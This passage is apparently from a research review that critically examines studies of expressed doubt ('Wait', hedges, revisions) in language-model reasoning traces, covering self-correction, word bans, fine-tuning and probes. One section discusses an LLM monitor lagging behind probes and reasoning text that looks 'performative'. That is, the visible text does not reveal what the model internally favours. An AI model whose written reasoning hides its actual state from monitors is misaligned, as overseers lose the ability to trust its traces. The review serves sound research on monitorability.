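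Even the smaller gap is uncertain. When the researchers ran the regression for Qwen2.5-1.5B separately at each temperature, they got 6.2 points at the highest temperature and between 0.3 and 1.1 at the other three. The combined estimate of 8.3 is higher than all four, though it would normally fall within their range. Unlike the separate regressions, the combined one doesn't control for the stage of training, but the researchers don't say whether that explains the difference.

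All of these estimates link shifts to lower accuracy, but they don't show that shifts cause errors. Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and makes a mistake in 40 attempts. In 10 of those 40 it changes course after the mistake, and 3 of the 10 end up right. Traces with a shift are then right 30% of the time and traces without one 67% of the time (60 of 90), yet changing course has raised overall accuracy from 60% to 63%. Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove this effect, because some attempts had already gone wrong before the shift. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro call shifts "generally harmful to accuracy", but shifts that help a little could produce the same figures.

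In the crosswords, traces with a shift were right twice as often as the others. Cryptic clues have a misleading surface reading, so dropping a first interpretation may help more there than in mathematics. But the result comes from only about 1,000 traces with a shift. When traces are compared within the same clue, the lead shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is not significantly different from zero. At the highest temperature, traces with a shift have lower raw accuracy than the others. Elsewhere the paper reports a 6.2-point deficit for the same number of crossword traces and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

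The study also provides little evidence about reasoning models that can reason at length. Its mathematics prompt sets a limit of 750 tokens, far below the thousands that reasoning models normally use. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 prompts in the same format, it solved only about 54% of the MATH-500 problems. The best models exceed 95% on that set, according to *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The limit probably cut short much of the reasoning that the study examined. The paper also gives two shift rates for R1 in mathematics, 0.00% to 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the detailed results. The detailed results include counts, such as 188 of 4,000 traces, so the higher rate is more likely to be right.

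### After the first answer

Kang and colleagues compared the first and final answers within the same trace, which avoids comparing good attempts with bad ones. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and the researchers treated the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection. In the invented trace about the divisors of 360, the candidates are 6, 24 and 24, so the first reflection is a correction and the second is a confirmation.

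More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because it is a share of reflections, not of mistakes. Suppose 100 traces contain four candidate answers each, so there are 300 reflections. If the first answer is right in 80 traces and the model later corrects 3 of the other 20, only 1% of reflections are corrections. But accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, and the model fixes 15% of its initial mistakes.

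Kang and colleagues' method also misses any backtracking that happens before the first answer. When the invented trace switches from listing divisors to factorising, it has not yet produced a candidate answer, so the method counts the switch as part of the first try. On harder problems, the first answer came later in the trace and fewer reflections followed it. The researchers conclude that models reflect more on problems where reflection is less needed, but on hard problems much of the reconsidering may instead happen before the model reaches any answer.

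*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) looked for corrections anywhere in the trace, using GPT-5 to flag traces in which the model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. GPT-5 flagged between 622 and 755 traces for each of four reasoning models, but no more than 44 for any of six models without reasoning training. Successful self-correction is therefore much more common in reasoning models, even if it seldom happens after a complete first answer.

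In 65% to 78% of the flagged traces from reasoning models, the correction responded to a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In the rest, the model questioned a step without any visible error. On average, the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4% of these cases, from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the model was usually rechecking correct reasoning. This wastes tokens but may still be worthwhile, since nothing else in the trace would have exposed the real errors.

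### Prompting a second look

An experimenter can also prompt a model to reconsider. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had their models answer each problem, then queried them again with an added cue, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose by 8.41 points in mathematics, 0.45 in crosswords and 0.01 in Rush Hour. The larger models were tested only on mathematics. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts of answers that changed.

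| Model (mathematics) | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The small Qwen model lost its right answers at the same rate as it corrected its wrong ones. It still gained overall because it had about twice as many wrong answers to begin with:

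change in accuracy = share wrong × correction rate − share right × loss rate

For this model, that is 0.68 × 0.23 − 0.32 × 0.23, a gain of about 8 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would lose about 14 points. A stronger model would probably abandon fewer right answers, but the formula shows why a gain for a weak model doesn't carry over to a strong one.

The researchers didn't report a second pass without the cue, so we can't tell whether the cue caused the gain. A fresh attempt under identical conditions would have the same average accuracy as the first, so luck is a poor explanation. But the second pass also gave the model another token budget, and "Let's think this through step by step" resembles a prompt long used to draw out reasoning. The researchers tried three other wordings, but all of them told the model that its reasoning was or might be wrong.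 A useful control would give the model the same extra tokens with a neutral instruction to continue.

According to the abstract, triggering reconsideration when the model is uncertain "reliably improves accuracy". Uncertainty here means the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next words. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth of its mathematics answers and 5.8 on the rest. However, only 19.7% of the uncertain answers were correct at first, against 35.9% of the others, so the model had more mistakes to correct among them. In a regression that controlled for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer predicted success on the second pass for either Qwen model, and for Llama it predicted slightly less success. A smaller test with the three other wordings found a strong link, so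 the evidence is mixed.

Kim and colleagues ran a related experiment that did include a condition without a cue. They took wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut them off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length, and had the model continue, either directly or after an inserted sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." Inserting doubt led the model to correct around 15% of the wrong solutions. The advantage over continuing directly was largest when the cut came near the end, where continuing directly corrected almost none. Sentences that only expressed doubt worked about as well as those that also proposed another check.

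This is good evidence that written doubt can change an outcome, because the continuations start from the same text. It doesn't show that doubt improves accuracy overall, since every solution in the experiment was wrong and the experiment therefore couldn't measure how often doubt turns a right answer into a wrong one. The experiment also used base models, which rarely correct themselves, so adding a "Hmm" may do less for a model that already writes dozens.

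### Banning the words

If the words matter, a model that can't write them should do worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* by banning the words during generation. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score that determines how likely that token is to come next. The researchers set the banned tokens' scores so low that the model would almost never choose them. They banned "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe", "check" and "verify", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any".

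The table shows accuracy without and with the ban, and the change in the number of tokens.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

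Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, by at most 2.3 points. Each AIME exam has 30 problems and the researchers ran each one five times, so 2 points equal three attempts out of 150. These differences are too small to show whether the ban helps or harms, but they rule out a large drop in accuracy.

The scoring may hide some harm from the ban. A trace that reached 32,768 tokens before the model finished counted as wrong, so a ban that shortens traces can raise accuracy just by letting the model finish more of them. The paper doesn't report how many traces reached the limit.

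The ban reduced accuracy more on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's accuracy fell by 1.8 to 7.3 points on four sets, while its traces became 40% to 60% shorter. On the hardest of these sets its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the method works "without compromising model utility". QvQ-72B-Preview's accuracy fell by 0.1 to 4 points on the same sets.

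Training also seems to matter. The three models in the table were trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which learned to reason by distillation. With the words banned, these models did about as well as Qwen3-32B on AMC 2023, but they lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they learned from, so removing the words breaks their reasoning. But the distilled models were also smaller, which could explain the difference instead.

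Kim and colleagues' results make size a less likely explanation. When they banned nine expressions of doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "might", in the distilled models R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, performance fell by around 10%. The larger model is about the same size as QwQ-32B, whose performance barely fell in Wang and colleagues' test. But the two studies banned different words, so the comparison is only suggestive.

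A ban on words doesn't stop a model from checking its work. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid solution to an equation and tested its final numbers. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. Kim and colleagues found that models sometimes used other words to express doubt. The experiments therefore show that many models can do without these particular words, at least on mathematics, but not whether they could do without reconsidering.

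### Training on traces without doubt

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent such substitutions by fine-tuning the models. They told each model to "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps", collected its traces for 800 problems it answered correctly under this instruction, and trained it on those traces. They then tested it on AIME 2024.

| Model | Correct answers before (of 30) | Correct answers after (of 30) |
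|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 (13.3%) | 2 (6.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15 (50.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24 (80.0%) | 13 (43.3%) |

The drop for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 30 problems. The first three models each lost only two to four correct answers, too few to mean much individually. But all five models did worse, even though every training trace had reached the right answer.

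According to the paper, the new traces differ from the model's natural reasoning only in lacking expressed doubt, but the instruction to proceed directly could also have made the model skip steps, consider fewer approaches or check less. Requiring the model to solve each problem in this mode probably favoured easy problems. The experiment also has no comparison model fine-tuned on its own traces with the doubt left in, so fine-tuning itself could have caused part of the loss.

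Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, made that comparison in another paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of its own correct responses, with 800 in each. The model had written one set normally and the other after being given the full solution, which left little reason for doubt.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
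|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written normally | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution visible | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Fine-tuning a model on 800 of its own traces therefore does little damage in itself. The loss comes from something about the traces written with the solution visible, which lack more than doubt. They averaged about 2,000 tokens, against 12,000 for the normal ones. When the researchers compared the two kinds of trace on 100 problems, doubt markers fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8, a factor of about 21. The responses were also seven times shorter, so the markers were only three times rarer per token. A model that can see the solution also doesn't need to search for it, and another model that imitates its trace may learn to state a key step before finding any reason for it.

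The same paper reports a more targeted test in reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO would credit a "Wait" in a right solution along with everything else, but the researchers changed the advantage for ten markers of doubt:

advantage of a marker = the smaller of (its normal advantage, −0.5)

A "Wait" in a correct solution with an advantage of +1.73 therefore got −0.5, while the other tokens kept their +1.73. Training with this penalty produced shorter responses and lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO. Because the penalty applies directly to the words, this result is better evidence that doubt matters than either fine-tuning experiment provides. But the training could also have discouraged the checks that usually follow the words, and the shorter responses suggest that more than the wording changed.

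Accuracy can rise even when a model expresses less doubt. In self-distillation, one copy of a model sees the solution and teaches another copy that doesn't. Earlier work found that this method gave higher accuracy than GRPO on chemistry, tool use and coding, with shorter responses and fewer markers of doubt. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments, however, it reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 by about 40%. They suggest that doubt is more useful on unfamiliar problems. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the same types appear in training and testing. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems come from other sources.

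To test this explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on sets of 1 to 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which the model hadn't trained on, self-distillation did worst when the training set was smallest. These results fit the idea that training on a narrow set of problems favors a direct style that fails on other problems. But the training changed the length and content of the responses as well as the doubt they expressed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of doubt.

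Training on traces full of doubt can also improve a model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and two Qwen3 base models on 800 traces from stronger reasoning models, and their performance on AIME 2024 improved by up to 2.6 times. The traces contained "Wait" 77 times on average. Other models got worse after training on the same data, and those models had given "Wait" and "Alternatively" very low probabilities beforehand. The traces also contained longer searches and more checking, so, as with the removals, the effect can't be attributed to the words alone.

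An experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests how such training helps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct traces cut off at the first, second and later candidate answers, up to the sixth, using the same number of training tokens for each version. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those cut at the first. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers suggest that the repeated answers expose the model to several ways of solving a problem. If so, training on traces full of reflection can improve a model that still rarely corrects itself, and removing the reflection could hurt its performance without much effect on its corrections.

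### Why the two kinds of removal disagree

Banning words such as "Wait" reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's performance by around 10%, while fine-tuning it on traces that express no doubt reduced its AIME 2024 score from 80.0% to 43.3%. A ban doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that can't write "Wait, is that right?" can still write "Let me test this with n = 3" and carry out the same check. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model imitates whole traces. If those traces contain few checks, the model may stop checking as well as stop writing "Wait".

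The larger loss therefore doesn't prove that doubt is essential, because fine-tuning may also have taught the model to search less. Doubt may still be useful despite the smaller loss, since the model may have kept checking in other words. Some probe studies have found that a model's internal state changes when it backtracks, but this doesn't show what the answer would have been without backtracking.

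A better experiment would change the words and the checking separately. Starting from one model's traces, an editor could produce four training sets on the same problems:

| | Expressions of doubt kept | Expressions of doubt removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks and alternatives kept** | Original trace | "Wait, is that right? Try n = 3" becomes "Try n = 3" |
| **Checks and alternatives removed** | "Wait, is that right? Yes" | Direct solution |

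All four sets would need to be about equally long, which might mean padding the shorter traces with neutral text, such as restatements of the problem. If only checking matters, models trained on either set in the top row should do equally well, and both should do better than models trained on the bottom row. If the words matter in themselves, removing them should reduce accuracy even when every check remains. The words might also help by prompting checks that the model wouldn't otherwise make. In that case, the model trained without them would check less often on new problems, even though its training traces contained just as many checks.

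The editing is feasible but imperfect. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove hedges from finished traces and leave the rest alone, a few expressions of doubt remained. The test would also need far more than one attempt at each of 30 problems, because a single answer would then change the score by 3.3 points.

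## Do expressions of doubt match what the model internally favours?

Expressions of doubt match a model's internal state only loosely, and mostly when whole traces are compared. In two large reasoning models, traces where the preference for an answer was weak or changing had about twice as many revisions per step as traces where it was strong throughout. But individual revisions don't reliably come just before or after a change in the favoured answer, and models write "wait" about as often after settling on an answer as before.

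### Three ways to find the favoured answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to find out which answer a model favours partway through a trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which usually requires several steps of reasoning.

A probe uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token, to identify the answer it favours. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on traces cut off at random points to predict the letter the model would finally choose. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, where chance is about 28%, a simple probe that uses one token at a time was right only 31.9% of the time. A probe that learns which tokens matter and combines them was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over positions in the trace.

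A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model may not be using that information yet. On an easy question, the probe might compute part of the answer itself. The researchers tried to rule this out by training another probe on random labels, which did no better than chance. However, random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so any probe would score at chance, however capable it was. A probe can also miss a preference the model has, especially on a kind of question the probe wasn't trained on.

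A forced answer is the one a model gives when its reasoning is cut off. It avoids some of these problems because it comes from the model itself. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option. In the invented trace about the divisors of 360, the forced answer would probably be 6 after the first calculation, and it would be 24 after the correction.

But forcing an answer interrupts the model in an unfamiliar way and may make it choose before it otherwise would. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B, forced answers predicted the final answer less well in the second half of the trace than in the first. The probes were close to perfect by the end, so the models had probably not lost track of their answers. The researchers suggest that the forced answers depended too heavily on whatever calculation the model was doing when interrupted.

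In the third method, a second language model, called a monitor, reads only the trace so far and predicts which answer the first model will choose. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it not to solve the question itself, not to count a neutral review of the options as evidence, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. These instructions stop the monitor from reporting its own answer as the model's, but they also make it slow to detect a preference that is only implied in the text. The text's apparent lag behind the model's internal preference therefore depends partly on how cautious the monitor is.

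### Easy questions and hard questions

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while the monitor needed much more of the text. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% from DeepSeek-R1's first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative because it reads like deliberation even while the model strongly favours one answer throughout.

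On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the monitor all started much lower and improved gradually. To summarise the difference between the two question sets, the researchers compared how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace:

gap measure = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

They averaged this over the trace and repeated it with forced answers in place of the probe.

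| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The measure compares slopes, so it shows whether the monitor's accuracy is catching up with the probe's, but not how far behind it is. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over a trace while the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap measure is 0.6. If the probe instead rises from 50% to 90% and the monitor from 20% to 60%, the measure is 0, although the monitor is always 30 points behind. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the monitor and probe improved at nearly the same rate, but the text may still have revealed less than the probe could detect. For GPT-OSS,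 the monitor was still catching up on GPQA-Diamond, at about half the rate on MMLU.

Weak probes could have created part of the contrast between easy and hard questions. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where they were right 67.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. But forced answers, which need no training, show the same contrast.

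On easy questions, most of the text after the first steps also had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. A model that favours B may still be genuinely checking it when it goes through the other options, and on a few questions the check may change the answer.

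### Do revisions appear only where belief shifts?

If a model wrote revisions for show, they should be equally common whether or not it favours one answer throughout the trace. Boppana and colleagues report in their abstract that backtracking and similar turns occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts", but their figures support a weaker claim.

The researchers called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On MMLU, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this standard. Gemini then marked each step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered.

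| Revisions per step | Highly confident traces | Other traces | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.089 |

Revisions were about twice as common in the other traces as in the confident ones, but they were not rare in either. At DeepSeek-R1's rates, 50 steps would contain an average of one revision in a confident trace and a little over two in the others.

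The last column makes it possible to estimate where the revisions fell. If h is the share of DeepSeek-R1's steps that belong to confident traces, then

0.020 × h + 0.045 × (1 − h) = 0.038

so h is about 0.28. Confident traces therefore contained about 0.28 × 0.020 ÷ 0.038, or 15%, of the revisions. The other 85% fell in traces that contained 72% of the steps, so much of that share only reflects how much text those traces held. For GPT-OSS, the same calculation puts about 10% of the revisions in confident traces, which contained about 16% of the steps.

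The comparison also doesn't isolate large shifts in belief. A trace counts as "other" if the probe starts at 85% and climbs smoothly to 100%, or if it briefly dips to 89%. Question difficulty may explain part of the difference, as it does for hedges and errors.

The researchers told Gemini to flag only genuine changes of course, so the rates would leave out a "Wait" that the model follows with the same calculation. This makes the revisions look more meaningful than a simple word count would. The result is evidence that real changes of course are more common in less confident traces, but it doesn't show how often a confident model writes "Wait" without changing course.

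Boppana and colleagues also tested whether revisions and belief shifts occur close together. They defined a shift as a change of 20% in the probability of the top answer between two consecutive steps. After each shift or revision, they checked the next ten steps for the other. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, which suggests that the text reflected a change that had already happened. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. On both sets of questions, a shift was hardly more likely after a revision than at other times.

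The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. According to the main text, its revisions tended to come before the shifts. According to the appendix, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, and the pattern reversed on GPQA-Diamond. Changing the window size or the threshold for a shift also altered the results substantially. The researchers found no consistent local relationship.

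In some traces, expressed doubt does match what the model internally favours. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe changed to another answer.

### Doubt after the answer has settled

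Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point where a model settles on its answer and counted markers on either side of it. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After every sentence of a trace, they forced an answer and recorded its probability, measured at the answer's first token. With p(i) for the probability after sentence i,

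commitment boundary = the sentence i with the largest rise, p(i) − p(i − 1)

If the probabilities after five successive sentences are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.95, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where the probability rises most, by 0.62. The rise was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, it was typically 4.6 times the second-largest rise. After the boundary, the probability stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with the full trace.

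Much of the trace often came after the boundary. Gemma often reached it after only 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The position depended more on the model family than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. The choice of traces may explain some of this disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues left out every trace where the model could already give the right answer without reasoning. In Boppana and colleagues' study, the text lagged most on those easy questions.

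The researchers then measured how many sentences had a marker among their first three words. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common markers both before and after the boundary. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but", with similar rates before and after it. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in two of the three models, but no marker shifted in the same direction in all three. A reader therefore can't tell from a "wait" whether the model has settled on its answer.

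The models did revise some answers before the boundary. In many of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, forcing an answer at some point produced a fairly confident guess that the model later replaced. These traces averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for the others. So the same expressions of doubt can accompany real changes of answer early in a trace and repeated checks of a settled answer later.

The later checks may still be useful. Researchers can find the boundary only once they have the whole trace. If a late check had exposed an error, the model would have moved to a new answer, and the largest rise would often have come after that check. Checks that find errors therefore tend to fall before the boundary and checks that find nothing wrong tend to fall after it, as they would for a careful person who checks every calculation.

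Scalena and colleagues also tested whether models use the later text. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, they changed some of the numbers by up to 5, either before or after the boundary, and forced a new answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs if the changes came after the boundary and in 61% if they came before it. When they changed 50%, the answer stayed the same in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively.

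The comparison is biased towards finding that the later text matters less. The researchers removed everything after the boundary when they altered numbers before it, but when they altered numbers after it, they left the original derivation for the model to use. Even so, heavy changes to the later text altered the answer in 28% of runs. The paper's claim that post-boundary steps have "little to no influence on final outputs" therefore holds for the text the model wrote, but not for all text that could appear there.

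Scalena and colleagues mention that the later text might also help calibrate the model's internal confidence. Forced answers don't measure this possible effect, but it would fit the finding by Yoon and colleagues that stated confidence becomes more accurate over the course of a trace even when the answer hardly changes.

### Rethinking and rechecking

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, separated two kinds of "Wait" using a similar jump. They cut traces off at successive points, prompted for the answer, and recorded the probability of the correct one. The jump is where the average of the next four probabilities exceeds the average of the previous four by the most. They call a "Wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall", which is mostly rechecking. A typical rethink begins "Wait, but actually", and a typical recall begins "Wait, but let me double-check".

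These labels depend only on position. If a model writes "Wait" before the jump and then goes off topic, the method still counts the "Wait" as rethinking. The labels also don't show that a "Wait" caused the jump, since a sentence can come before the jump without contributing to it. The researchers describe their analysis as correlational.

The method is more informative when it compares two models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1.1-32B have the same base model, but the first learned from about 800,000 examples and the second from only about 1,000 reasoning traces. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "Wait"s. But a "Wait" from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about four times as likely to be followed, within the next 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the right answer.

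Part of that difference arises because a trace has only one main jump, so writing 1.5 times as many "Wait"s would by itself reduce the share followed by the jump by about a third. This is far too little to explain a fourfold difference. It seems that a model can learn to write "Wait" from a small number of examples without learning to write it at useful moments. But the models may also differ in how well they solve the problems after the "Wait", which would affect the share too.

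Across whole traces, wording matched the models' confidence more clearly. Hwang and colleagues measured how likely a model was to start a paragraph with words more common in right traces, such as "Therefore", and subtracted the likelihood for words more common in wrong ones, such as "Wait". For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this difference correlated with stated confidence at 0.99. But the reported significance levels suggest that the calculation used only about five or six points per model, probably one per confidence level, and averaging within levels hides most of the variation between traces. When the researchers replaced stated confidence with the average log-probability of the trace's tokens, the correlation was 0.58. Some of that agreement arises because both quantities are calculated from the same token probabilities.

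### Internal features that precede "wait"

The studies above compare "wait" with the answer a model favours. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) instead looked for what in the activations makes the word more or less likely. They studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the base model it was made from, using a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of two related models into a shared list of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space and often corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the text.

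For each of 32,768 features, they estimated its effect just before the model wrote "wait":

effect = probability of "wait" − probability of "wait" with the feature set to zero

If "wait" has a probability of 0.40 and removing a feature would reduce it to 0.30, the feature's effect is 0.10. A negative effect means the feature makes "wait" less likely. Removing every feature separately would have taken too much computation, so the researchers approximated the effects using gradients. They then examined the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

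The features that made "wait" more likely were mostly active where the model backtracked or checked itself. Those that made it less likely were active in more varied places, including where the model expressed uncertainty, returned to an earlier step or finished its reasoning. A model that doesn't write "wait" is therefore not necessarily confident, since it may be expressing doubt in another way.

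Troitskii and colleagues tested what the features do by steering, which means adding them to or subtracting them from the model's activations as it writes. They first tried this on a single problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening features that make "wait" more likely often produced loops such as "wait wait wait", and weakening them made the word disappear. They think these features may only produce the word. Changing other features made the model start over, drift to unrelated subjects or repeat that it didn't know.

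They then steered four features, one at a time, on 100 MATH-500 problems, of which the model had solved 81 without steering.

| Feature number | Usual effect on "wait" | Problems solved | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Lowers | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Lowers | 81 | +39% |
| 25929 | Lowers | 79 | +21% |
| 31748 | Raises | 61 | +45% |

Steering with each of the four features made the responses longer, even for the three that normally make "wait" less likely, so it changed the reasoning and not just the choice of a word. Steering with feature 31748 led to 20 fewer correct answers, but the added direction was 1.5 times as large as the original activation, which could disrupt the model whatever the feature represents. The paper reports no comparison with a random direction of the same size, so this result doesn't show that more doubt is harmful.

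The experiment shows that a model's state before "wait" can influence the reasoning that follows, but not that this state represents doubt about the answer. The researchers chose the features for their effect on the word "wait". To test whether the features are related to what the model favours, one could make the model answer at the same points and check whether a feature becomes more active when the model's preference is weak or about to change.

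### Uncertainty about the next token

A model's uncertainty can also be measured from its next-token probabilities, without a probe or a forced answer. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked this uncertainty through the traces of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including two small reasoning models. They used GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. One of their measures is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

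Wrong traces mostly had higher entropy than right ones near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. Entropy also tended to fall more steeply in right traces. (The paper's abstract and detailed results both give this direction, but its discussion section gives the opposite.) The researchers summarised each trace with 30 figures based on entropy and two other measures. A simple classifier using these figures predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K, and 0.52 (close to chance) to 0.80 on ProntoQA.

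Entropy can be high even when a model does not doubt its answer, for example when it is choosing between "So" and "Then" to begin a sentence that would mean the same either way. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore also measured uncertainty about the eventual final answer at each point of the trace. For every model, this predicted errors on GSM8K less well than uncertainty about the next token did. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AUROC was 0.64 for the final answer and 0.77 for the next token.

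In one example, Qwen3-0.6B was asked how much more likely one outcome of a die roll was than another. It considered giving a difference or a ratio and wrongly chose the ratio. Uncertainty rose at that choice to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But the largest peaks came at the start of the trace and at the heading before the final answer, so a peak alone wouldn't have located the mistake.

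In the study, right and wrong traces differ internally well before the answer, and hedges and revision markers could match that difference. The researchers didn't test whether they do, since they didn't relate uncertainty to particular words. Each model also answered each question only once, so question difficulty could account for much of the difference between right and wrong traces.

### From a whole trace to a single "Wait"

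Because expressed doubt matches internal confidence at the level of whole traces, finding a revision in a randomly chosen step is weak evidence that the model did not favour one answer throughout. In Boppana and colleagues' data, about 28% of DeepSeek-R1's steps on MMLU belonged to highly confident traces, compared with about 15% of steps with a revision. A bare "Wait" should be weaker evidence, because the data count as revisions only what Gemini classified as real changes of course.

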